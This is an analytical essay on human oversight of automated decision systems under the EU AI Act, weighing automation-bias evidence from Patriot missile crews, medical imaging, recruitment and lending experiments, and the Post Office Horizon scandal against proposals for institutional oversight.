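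The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they must only "take measures to support" AI literacy and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) is therefore more important, because it still requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence.

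### Could anyone prove a breach?

A provider that breaches Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. But a regulator would first have to show that the oversight was ineffective, and Laux and Ruschemeier explain why this is difficult.

A single bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias. Imagine an experiment with 100 loan files for which an AI system's score is wrong. Officers who do not see the score decide 10 of the files wrongly, and officers who do see it decide 30 wrongly. The score evidently misled officers in about 20 cases, but nobody can tell which 20, because the other 10 errors would have happened anyway. Re-enacting a bank's review process this way would also be slow and expensive.

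Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect regulators and courts to rely on psychologists to study the conditions in which the overseers worked. The Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs, so an expert could see what the overseers had been told about the bias and use time stamps to check how long they spent on each case. This evidence would be much easier to get than proof of what an overseer was thinking, and it would show whether she had any real chance to disagree.

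The right answer may also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier give a recruitment example. A provider promises that its software will select every group at no less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the software has missed the target. But the difference is one person, and EU discrimination law does not rely on a fixed ratio. An overseer who accepts the shortlist may have trusted the software too much or made a sensible judgement. The error is easier to identify in Maria's case, where the credit record contains somebody else's debt.

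### Presence and effectiveness

The argument that Article 14 may protect people better than GDPR Article 22 rests on the difference between a person's presence and their ability to intervene. Baum and Laux maintain that Article 14 requires "genuine preparedness and capacity for effective intervention" as well as a position from which to intervene. Bauer likewise writes that the article requires the ability to override the system, not a person's presence. A bank that adds a clerk who signs everything gains nothing under Article 14, but the clerk might take the decision outside Article 22 on its bare wording.

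Baum and Laux add a complication that critics of oversight clauses could use. The officer who approves each loan may also be the person the bank assigns to oversee the system. She is then supposed to correct a process she is part of, which includes noticing her own habit of agreeing with the score. They regard this as a design problem. One solution would be to have someone else review a weekly sample of her decisions. That person could correct how she works in future, but couldn't stop the decisions she had already made.

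The main weakness of the argument, which Bauer identifies, is that regulators can see whether a deployer appointed someone and held a training course, but cannot easily tell whether that person would catch a mistake. Deployers may therefore concentrate on the paperwork. The American requirement of "positive human control" over Patriot sounded just as demanding as "effective" oversight, but Hawley thought officials had neglected it.

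Article 14 also regulates how providers design systems without giving an applicant like Maria a right to have a person reconsider her case. For that she still needs Article 22 of the GDPR. In the preprint of their article, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22, because the test in the SCHUFA judgment was how strongly the final decision depends on the score. The law firm DLA Piper thinks the two laws are converging on the same practical expectations, and recommends that organisations record and analyse every override. Such records would help a bank under both laws, but complying with one does not excuse it from the other.

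Some systems may also escape Article 14. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn a tool that merely supports a decision into one that makes it. They are right about automation bias, but the exemption is narrower than it looks because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, as most credit scores and applicant rankings do. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also say that a system remains high-risk despite human involvement if the person cannot in fact overturn the output.

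### The Patriot battery under the AI Act

Critics cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns against laws like Article 14, so it is useful to consider how Articles 14 and 26 would have applied to Patriot, with its manufacturer as the provider and the US Army as the deployer. The Act actually excludes military systems, and Patriot might not even count as an AI system. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which may describe how Patriot classified its targets.

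| What happened in 2003 | Likely breach | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The display showed a definite missile symbol, and in the F/A-18 case the crew had to open a separate tab to see the target's speed | Articles 14(1) and 14(4)(c), on the interface and interpreting the output | Provider |
| Tests had shown that the software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody warned the crews | Article 14(4)(a), on understanding the system's limitations | Provider, if it left this out of its documentation; otherwise the Army |
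| Trainers taught crews to trust the system and covered little about false alarms | Article 26(2), on competence and training | Army |
| The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment | Article 26(2), on necessary support | Army |
| In Hawley's account, an officer ordered launchers to ready without realising that the system would then fire | Articles 14(4)(a) and 26(2), on understanding the system and training | Both, depending on how clearly the display showed the engagement mode |

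The Tornado's crew would have had the best case under the second row, because a warning might have led the operators to wait before firing. The training would also have undermined point (b), since teaching operators to trust a system does nearly the opposite of keeping them aware that they may trust it too much.

The battery would have passed on Article 14's points about the crew's formal powers. The crew could decline to fire, as point (d) requires, and could abort a missile in flight, which partly meets point (e). But an inspector could still have found several breaches of Articles 14 and 26 before anyone died.

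Patriot's operators have little time to act. If Hawley is right to doubt that even well-trained people can reliably supervise such a system, a strict regulator would have to conclude that nobody can effectively oversee Patriot, so its provider may not sell it. A lenient regulator would require only "appropriate and proportionate" oversight, and might accept the arrangement that failed in 2003. Neither result is attractive for a weapon that has to stop ballistic missiles.

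Baum and Laux propose "anticipatory oversight" as a possible solution, in which people set limits on a system in advance and revise them as they see how it behaves. The narrower missile criteria that the British board wanted fit this idea well, and officers could have chosen them without time pressure. But Article 14(4) mostly describes someone who watches a system and steps in, so it is uncertain how far a regulator would accept limits set in advance as a substitute.

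None of these duties would have repaired the Tornado's IFF, and Article 14 might not have changed the Army's behaviour. But the crew's failure is weak evidence against the article, because Articles 14 and 26 forbid most of the conditions in which they failed.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in the Omnibus, citing late standards, late guidance and slow preparation by national authorities.

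| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The rules are much more lenient for older private systems. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore still be using a non-compliant credit-scoring system in 2035. The rule may also discourage improvements, because redesigning a confusing screen to help reviewers might count as a "significant change" and require the provider to comply with all the requirements at once.

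The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Someone overseeing a fleet of warehouse robots will probably depend on those rules rather than on Article 14.

Much now depends on the harmonised standards that the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write in 2023. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. If the standard on human oversight lets providers meet the awareness requirement by printing a warning, those that do so will be hard to challenge. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. They think testing each oversight arrangement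 for the bias might be the best measure, but expect legislators to balk at the cost. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

These standards were still unfinished when the legislators adopted the Omnibus in July 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for them, though it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product law. The draft guidelines on classification, open for consultation until 23 June 2026, cover which systems are high-risk, not what their overseers need. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. Other member states could read the article differently, and a provider that wants to sell a system across the EU in December 2027 has to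 design its screens and write its instructions well before then.

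## Do civilian reviewers fail as missile crews did?

The critics' fourth premise is that a benefits officer or credit analyst is in much the same position as a missile crew. The jobs differ most in how long people have to decide and what they can find out in that time. Their workload and training are more alike than one might expect. In some experiments with civilians, reviewers followed most of the machine's errors, while in others they caught most of them or ignored good advice.

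### How the jobs compare

The table describes typical conditions, and individual offices vary a great deal.

| | Missile crew | Benefits officer | Recruiter | Judge with a risk score | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to days | Often under a minute per CV | Minutes to weeks | Seconds to minutes per image |
| Cost of delay | The crew may die | A claimant waits for money | A job stays vacant | A defendant waits, perhaps in custody | Treatment starts later |
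| Independent information | Little beyond the display | Documents, a call to the claimant | CV, references, interview | Evidence and argument from both sides | The image, earlier scans, medical history |
| Machine errors they meet | Few, outside war and tests | Possibly several a day | Hard to count, because the best choice is often unclear | Hard to count, for the same reason | Depends on the task |
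| Feedback | Rare, and sometimes fatal to others | Mostly complaints | Only about people they hire | Mostly about people they release | Biopsies and follow-up scans, for some patients |
| Reversibility and appeal | None | Appeal and back payment | Little, once someone else has the job | Appeal, but nobody can give back time in prison | A second reading, if the disease has not progressed |

Access to independent information is probably the most important difference between civilian reviewers and missile crews. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only one check, the IFF interrogation, and it gave them no new information. A benefits officer can ring the claimant and ask about a payment that looks like undeclared income. A judge hears from a defence lawyer who has a strong motive to challenge the score. Delay is also much less risky for civilian reviewers, since an officer who waits a day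 for a payslip faces only a possible complaint.

A heavy caseload can remove both advantages. An officer with 300 files a day has no time for the phone call. She may see more wrong outputs in a month than a Patriot operator sees in a career, but that is useful practice only if somebody tells her which ones were wrong, and usually nobody does. A recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so he cannot easily learn when to doubt the software.

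Training may give soldiers an advantage over civilian reviewers. Patriot crews trained for the job, although much of that training taught the wrong lesson. An agency may give its clerks only an afternoon's introduction to new software. The West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues followed wrong advice less often than the public did.

Missile crews and civilian reviewers also have different reasons to agree with the machine. A crew that ignores a real missile may die, so it has good reason to act on a doubtful alarm. A clerk reviewing automated scores is in no physical danger, but agreeing with the score is still safer for her if her manager questions only the decisions that depart from it.

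### When does review reduce errors?

A simple model helps in comparing the experiments. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. If an override always corrects a wrong output and always spoils a right one, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she adds. Review helps only if the errors she catches, *e* × *d*, outnumber the errors she adds, (1 − *e*) × *f*. The table's figures are for a hypothetical reviewer who catches half the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of its correct outputs.

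| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 1.49% |

The same reviewer is very useful with the first machine, almost useless with the second and harmful with the third. Her corrections and her mistakes cancel out when the machine is wrong about 1.96 percent of the time. Making her more suspicious may not help. If she caught 80 percent of the second machine's errors but also overrode 3 percent of its correct outputs, the final error rate would rise from 2 percent to about 3.3 percent.

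A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so in this model she doesn't change the error rate. Her review still costs money and may falsely reassure people.

The model treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose an agency sends only refusals to a reviewer, and wrongly refusing someone is five times as harmful as wrongly paying them. Review by the original reviewer (*d* = 50 percent, *f* = 1 percent) would then be worthwhile if more than about 0.4 percent of the refusals were wrong. The model also holds *d* fixed. If reviewers check a better machine less carefully, the benefit of review will shrink faster than the table shows.

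### Doctors reading scans

Bauer cites a knee-scan experiment against Article 14 and gives a figure of 45.5 percent for automation bias. The experiment is weaker evidence against human review than that figure suggests, because the AI made the clinicians much more accurate.

Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed the same 200 knee scans twice, once with the AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2 percent without the AI and 96.4 percent with it. Across 8,000 readings in each condition, mistakes fell from about 1,020 to 290. The 45.5 percent figure comes from the 132 of those 290 mistakes in which a clinician was right without the AI but wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis. In 833 other readings, a clinician who was wrong without the AI was right after seeing its correct diagnosis. The bias accounts for a large share of the remaining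 mistakes partly because the AI prevented so many others.

In the published breakdown, the AI was wrong in about 9.1 percent of readings, and the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about two thirds of those. When the AI was right, the clinicians were wrong only about 0.7 percent of the time. Their review therefore cut the error rate from 9.1 percent to 3.6 percent. Clinicians working without the AI were wrong 12.8 percent of the time. The combination did much better than either alone, which makes the study hard to cite against human oversight.

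The study does support the critics on awareness. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system completely, especially when it reported low confidence. Some of the clinicians' worst results still came in the low-confidence range, and in part of that range they did worse than they had without help. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards accepted that the AI had misled them. But every participant got the warning, so the study could not measure how many errors it prevented.

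The least specialised clinicians were the most easily misled, but their accuracy also rose the most, from 79 percent to 95.5 percent, compared with a rise from 96.5 percent to 98.2 percent for the specialists. The researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans would have prevented about 42 percent of the cases where it misled clinicians and lost only about 3 percent of those where it corrected them. They did not test this with clinicians but calculated it from the same readings they had used to find the risky scans, so the estimate probably overstates the benefit.

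Knee scans are a favourable case for review because the clinicians had the evidence in front of them and only one question to answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that went much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

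| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 45.5 percent here is unrelated to the figure from the knee experiment. If the percentages in the middle column hold for the last 40 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists would have gotten about 38 percent of those ratings wrong. Only 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, so their review would have made the results worse. The very experienced radiologists would have gotten about 29 percent wrong, only slightly better than the suggestions alone.

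Few hospitals would keep an AI that was wrong in 30 percent of cases, so these totals are a poor guide to ordinary practice. The drop in accuracy is still striking, because trained people had the image in front of them and could have disagreed. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why the knee clinicians did so much better. They saw how confident the AI was and had seen examples of its mistakes, whereas the mammography readers started with ten correct suggestions in a row. Their task may also have been easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, which fits these results.

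Evidence from patient care is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites an older study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. That implies clinicians caught roughly three quarters of the errors, a higher share than the mammography readers caught.

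Explaining the machine's reasoning to reviewers may not help them much. In an experiment that Healthcare Dive summarised, a good AI model made clinicians more accurate at diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure, and explanations improved their accuracy slightly more. A systematically biased model made them less accurate, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the study covered hospitals in 13 American states and used nine written cases, so the clinicians could not examine the patients themselves.

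### Recruiters and lenders

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest European test of oversight in recruitment and lending. The study, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

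The researchers recruited 528 "applicants", who added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, then decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals later chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

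The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women on average. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians, despite a warning about bias.

But the participants hardly deferred to the machine. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants.

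Software that has only a small average influence on recruiters can still produce discrimination if it always pushes them in the same direction. Each recruiter may override it often and feel independent, but over thousands of decisions, software that favours men will disadvantage women. A regulator who looked only at override rates could easily miss this because the reviewers would seem sceptical.

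The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) summarised the result by saying that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on what human oversight is compared with. The generic AI's advice made the professionals' choices more biased against women than when they worked alone. But they ignored so much of that advice that an employer who let the AI decide everything would presumably have discriminated more.

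In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. Accountability is a common remedy for automation bias, and Dratsch suggests in an article by the Radiological Society of North America that people rely on a system less if they feel accountable for their own decisions. But a recruiter who feels accountable mainly to an employer may check whether a candidate will make money and pay little attention to whether the shortlist is fair.

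Other research on recruitment and advice supports the critics more directly. *Check the box!*, an experiment on preselecting job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve wrong recommendations. Even the 2021 draft of the AI Act named automation bias, so he goes too far in claiming that the Act did not consider human error in supervision at all.

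### Public officials and selective adherence

The most direct challenge to the critics comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, who published a set of Dutch experiments in 2023. Participants judged teachers using a prediction about each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, although a bias towards machines should have made it more likely to do so. A second experiment gave the same result.

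The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning people follow advice when it matches what they already believe about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

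These participants were members of the public. In a third experiment, with civil servants, the researchers again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. They suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to wrongly accuse parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

The results count heavily against the idea that people trust a computer just because it is a computer, but they are less reassuring about oversight. Someone who accepts bad advice from experts and algorithms equally often shows no bias towards machines in this design, but is still a poor reviewer. An average catch rate can also hide selective adherence. Suppose a system is wrong about 10 percent of majority applicants and 10 percent of an equally large group of minority applicants, and a reviewer catches 70 percent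 of the errors in the first group and 30 percent in the second. Her overall catch rate is 50 percent, the same as in the model above, but she leaves 3 percent of majority applicants and 7 percent of minority applicants with an uncaught error.

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line public officials about the algorithmic tools they used at work. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement. They ignored it less often, and rarely just deferred to it. Unlike laboratory studies, the interviews asked about decisions officials made in their actual jobs. But people are poor judges of how much they defer to a tool, as the interviews with the knee clinicians showed. Snow's interviews are therefore better evidence that officials believe they exercise judgement than that they actually do.

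### High volumes and language models

Most of these experiments gave people a few dozen cases and some reason to care about them, but many civilian reviewers have more cases and no such reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Accepting a suggestion is usually easier than changing it, so software can discourage corrections even if nobody intended it to. An agency creates the same incentive if it makes officers write a paragraph to justify each override but nothing to justify an approval.

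Reviewing text from a language model may be harder still, because it often reads well even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee a language model that had graded students' answers. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. That is less than the minute or so the British board gave the Tornado crew, although a wrong grade is much easier to correct. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other strategies, such as identifying where the model tended to make mistakes and checking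 there, or concentrating on borderline cases.

The workshops did not measure how many errors participants missed, so they can't show whether the preferred strategies work better. They show how a conscientious reviewer can end up doing nominal review. She has the authority and skill to correct a grade and starts out wanting to review properly, but she has time only for a glance. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. Reviewers would then have fewer errors to find but could still wrongly change just as many correct grades.

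### The Post Office scandal

The Georgetown brief cites the UK Post Office scandal as an example of automation bias. Reviewers in that case had plenty of time, but they still failed. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the sub-postmaster who ran it usually had to repay the money and could face prosecution for theft or false accounting.

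People took part at every stage. Investigators interviewed the sub-postmasters, lawyers decided whether to prosecute, and judges and juries heard the cases over months. The process still failed to catch the machine's errors, which suggests that having time and many people involved is not enough.

Automation bias probably explains part of the failure. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and a sub-postmaster had little chance of finding that evidence in a system she did not control. Investigators may have believed a printed shortfall because people generally trust accounting systems. They should have been more suspicious when theft seemed to become common among people with clean records soon after new software arrived. As with Patriot's missile alarms, even a small rate of false shortfalls can account for many of the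 accusations when real thieves are rare.

Many of the sub-postmasters who used Horizon did not defer to it. They insisted that its figures were wrong, called the helpline and asked for an investigation. The Post Office had the power to act on their complaints, but it often told them that nobody else was having problems. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about when he gave expert evidence for the prosecution. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them to defendants.

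Management failure is therefore the better explanation, especially for how long the scandal lasted. An organisation that receives years of complaints and withholds evidence of faults is behaving quite differently from a clerk who trusts a number on a screen. Kahn and colleagues similarly note in their West Point paper that harm from military AI can come from decisions at the top of the hierarchy without any operator showing automation bias. Management's conduct in the scandal is closer to the Army's silence about Patriot's known classification errors than to anything the missile crews did.

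The scandal also shows that a right of appeal may give little protection in practice. Most of the convictions stood until Parliament quashed them by statute in 2024. By then some of the sub-postmasters had served prison sentences, and others had died.

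## What should the law require besides a human reviewer?

Many critics of oversight clauses don't want machines to decide alone. Green, like Crootof and colleagues, would keep people involved in many decisions but wants the law to regulate much more than whether somebody is present. Green puts the burden of justifying an algorithm on the agency that wants to use it. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for the whole system of person and machine.

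### What 41 policies ask of people

Green sorted the policies in his survey by what they ask of the person.

| Approach | Number of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare supervisors can depart from a computer's risk score |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on police and other official uses of facial recognition |

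He argues that all three approaches are flawed because people cannot do what the policies ask. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade and often change nothing, because in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision already. Discretion helps only if people use it well. London police officers judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

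Under policies that call for "meaningful" human input, reviewers should have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that many reviewers already have this authority and use it badly. Explanations can make people more likely to trust wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the advice.

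The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and the clinicians reading knee scans corrected most of the AI's wrong diagnoses. A judge who detains someone the software would release may weigh public safety differently, which isn't necessarily a mistake, although the racial disparity is much harder to excuse.

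Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, provided they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the program. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it changes no decisions, and needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion if it does. There is a middle position, in which a score tips close cases without settling the rest. But the warnings were a weak safeguard. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment which found that similar warnings had limited effects.

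### Institutional oversight

Green would replace reliance on reviewers with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get approval from the public or an elected body.

The agency would first check for red lines, meaning uses that no level of accuracy could justify. Green counts police facial recognition among them. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if open and rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate and fair enough for the stakes, whether or not staff trust it.

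| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Checking whether an income falls below a fixed limit needs little discretion, far less than deciding whether a child is safe at home. Green therefore accepts almost complete automation for some decisions and warns that too much human involvement in them could make the results worse.

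If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Until it does, the law would presume that human oversight does not work. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public first, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, because judges' use of algorithms has changed over time.

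He points to existing procedures for the approval stage. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting. American federal agencies publish proposed regulations, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

The proposal holds algorithms to a standard that the existing human process does not have to meet. Suppose caseworkers get 15 percent of decisions wrong on their own and would get 10 percent wrong with an algorithm's help. The higher error rate would continue until the agency finished its trials and won approval. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. He notes that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the existing process unchanged, but that doesn't help if the algorithm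 was the best available reform. It would be fairer to measure the caseworkers' unaided error rate in the same trial and publish both figures.

Public approval is risky because voters may welcome a harsh fraud detector aimed at people they dislike. Red lines offer some protection, but someone has to decide what they are. The approval stage is also hard to apply to private lenders, which have no city council to approve their systems, although a regulator could assess their trials instead.

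Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI to score credit, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe their human oversight in the assessment and send the results to a regulator. But Article 27 does not require them to prove that the oversight works or to get anyone's approval.

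### The MABA-MABA trap

A lawmaker who falls into the MABA-MABA trap adds a person and expects to combine human flexibility with a machine's speed and consistency. Crootof and colleagues object that this expectation ignores how the two affect each other. The person may slow the machine down and make its results less consistent, and the machine may work too fast for her to exercise the judgement she was there to contribute.

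In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, pilots were expected to handle the unexpected without the information they needed. Boeing blamed the pilots at first, but investigators found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system called MCAS. Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about MCAS, so pilots' training materials included too little about it. The company had also rejected a warning light that would have shown when MCAS failed to activate.

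But leaving people out can be worse. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people never checked, and if they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any employee taking part. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed.

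The reviewers may have caught far more than half of the errors. If 93 of every 100 accusations were false and reviewers kept all seven true ones, they would have to reject about 87 of the false ones to bring the error rate among the remaining accusations down to 44 percent. This assumes that the reviewed cases resembled the others, and Crootof and colleagues do not say whether they did. The state later settled a lawsuit by agreeing to involve a person in every fraud decision. That was probably a large improvement, but an agency that is wrong 44 percent of the time should not take people's wages.

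### Nine reasons to have a person there

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play. The right-hand column is not part of their list.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Can a powerless reviewer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fix errors and bias, or adapt the result to an unusual case | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
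| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Only if she understands it |
| Dignity | Show respect for the person affected | Doubtful |
| Accountability | Take responsibility for the outcome | Only as a scapegoat |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Yes |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Yes |

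The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns are evidence about whether human oversight corrects errors. So is an opposite case from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was probably false. These cases can't show whether Maria, whose credit record contained somebody else's debt, deserves an explanation from a person. Respect for dignity can be a reason to require a human decision about a person, but as Crootof and colleagues point out, that reason doesn't apply to an incoming missile.

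An accident can show that a reviewer failed to correct errors without showing that human review is worthless. A loan officer who is no more accurate than a credit score could still tell an applicant which debt had lowered the score, and the applicant could then contest the record. The officer would need to understand the score to do this, but would not need the power to change it.

Critics would be largely right to answer that a powerless reviewer serves none of the purposes that matter to the person affected by the decision. An officer who sees only a red light, for example, can't explain the refusal to her. The roles that a powerless reviewer can fill mostly serve the organisation or the reviewer. Friction is a partial exception, because requiring a clerk to click on every fraud accusation limits how many the agency can send in a day. Defenders of oversight clauses therefore can't use the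 list of roles to justify a clause that a token reviewer would satisfy.

The list affects what evidence people should look for. To find out whether review helps applicants contest decisions, researchers would have to ask whether applicants understood the reasons and whether their challenges succeeded. Surveys of public confidence are less useful, because a token reviewer might make a bad decision look more legitimate. In a 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people found legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved, though the source of the data mattered far more to them.

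One proposal is for lawmakers to specify the human reviewer's role, or to make companies specify it. Companies might get lighter supervision for stating the role honestly and a fine for refusing to state it. But few companies would admit that an employee is there to take the blame, and a profession that wants to protect its jobs can always claim that its members are there to correct errors.

### Lessons from trains, reactors and medical devices

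The other main recommendation from Crootof and colleagues is to regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together. They take three American examples.

- **Railways:** Detailed federal rules cover the systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers must give the operator enough warning before she has to act and tell her promptly what the system is doing and why. A display may use no more than seven colours.
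- **Nuclear reactors:** Certain applicants for a construction permit must submit a control-room design that follows current research on how people work with machines. The regulator's guidelines on these designs run to 563 pages.
- **Medical devices:** Makers of certain devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. The guidance leaves much of the design to the maker, because devices and their users vary so much.

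These case studies describe what the rules require but don't show how many accidents they prevented. All three come from fields where failures can kill people and expert agencies have the resources to supervise closely. Counting train crashes is much easier than deciding whether a shortlist was fair, and the authors concede that it may be nearly impossible to verify whether a reviewer protects something as vague as dignity.

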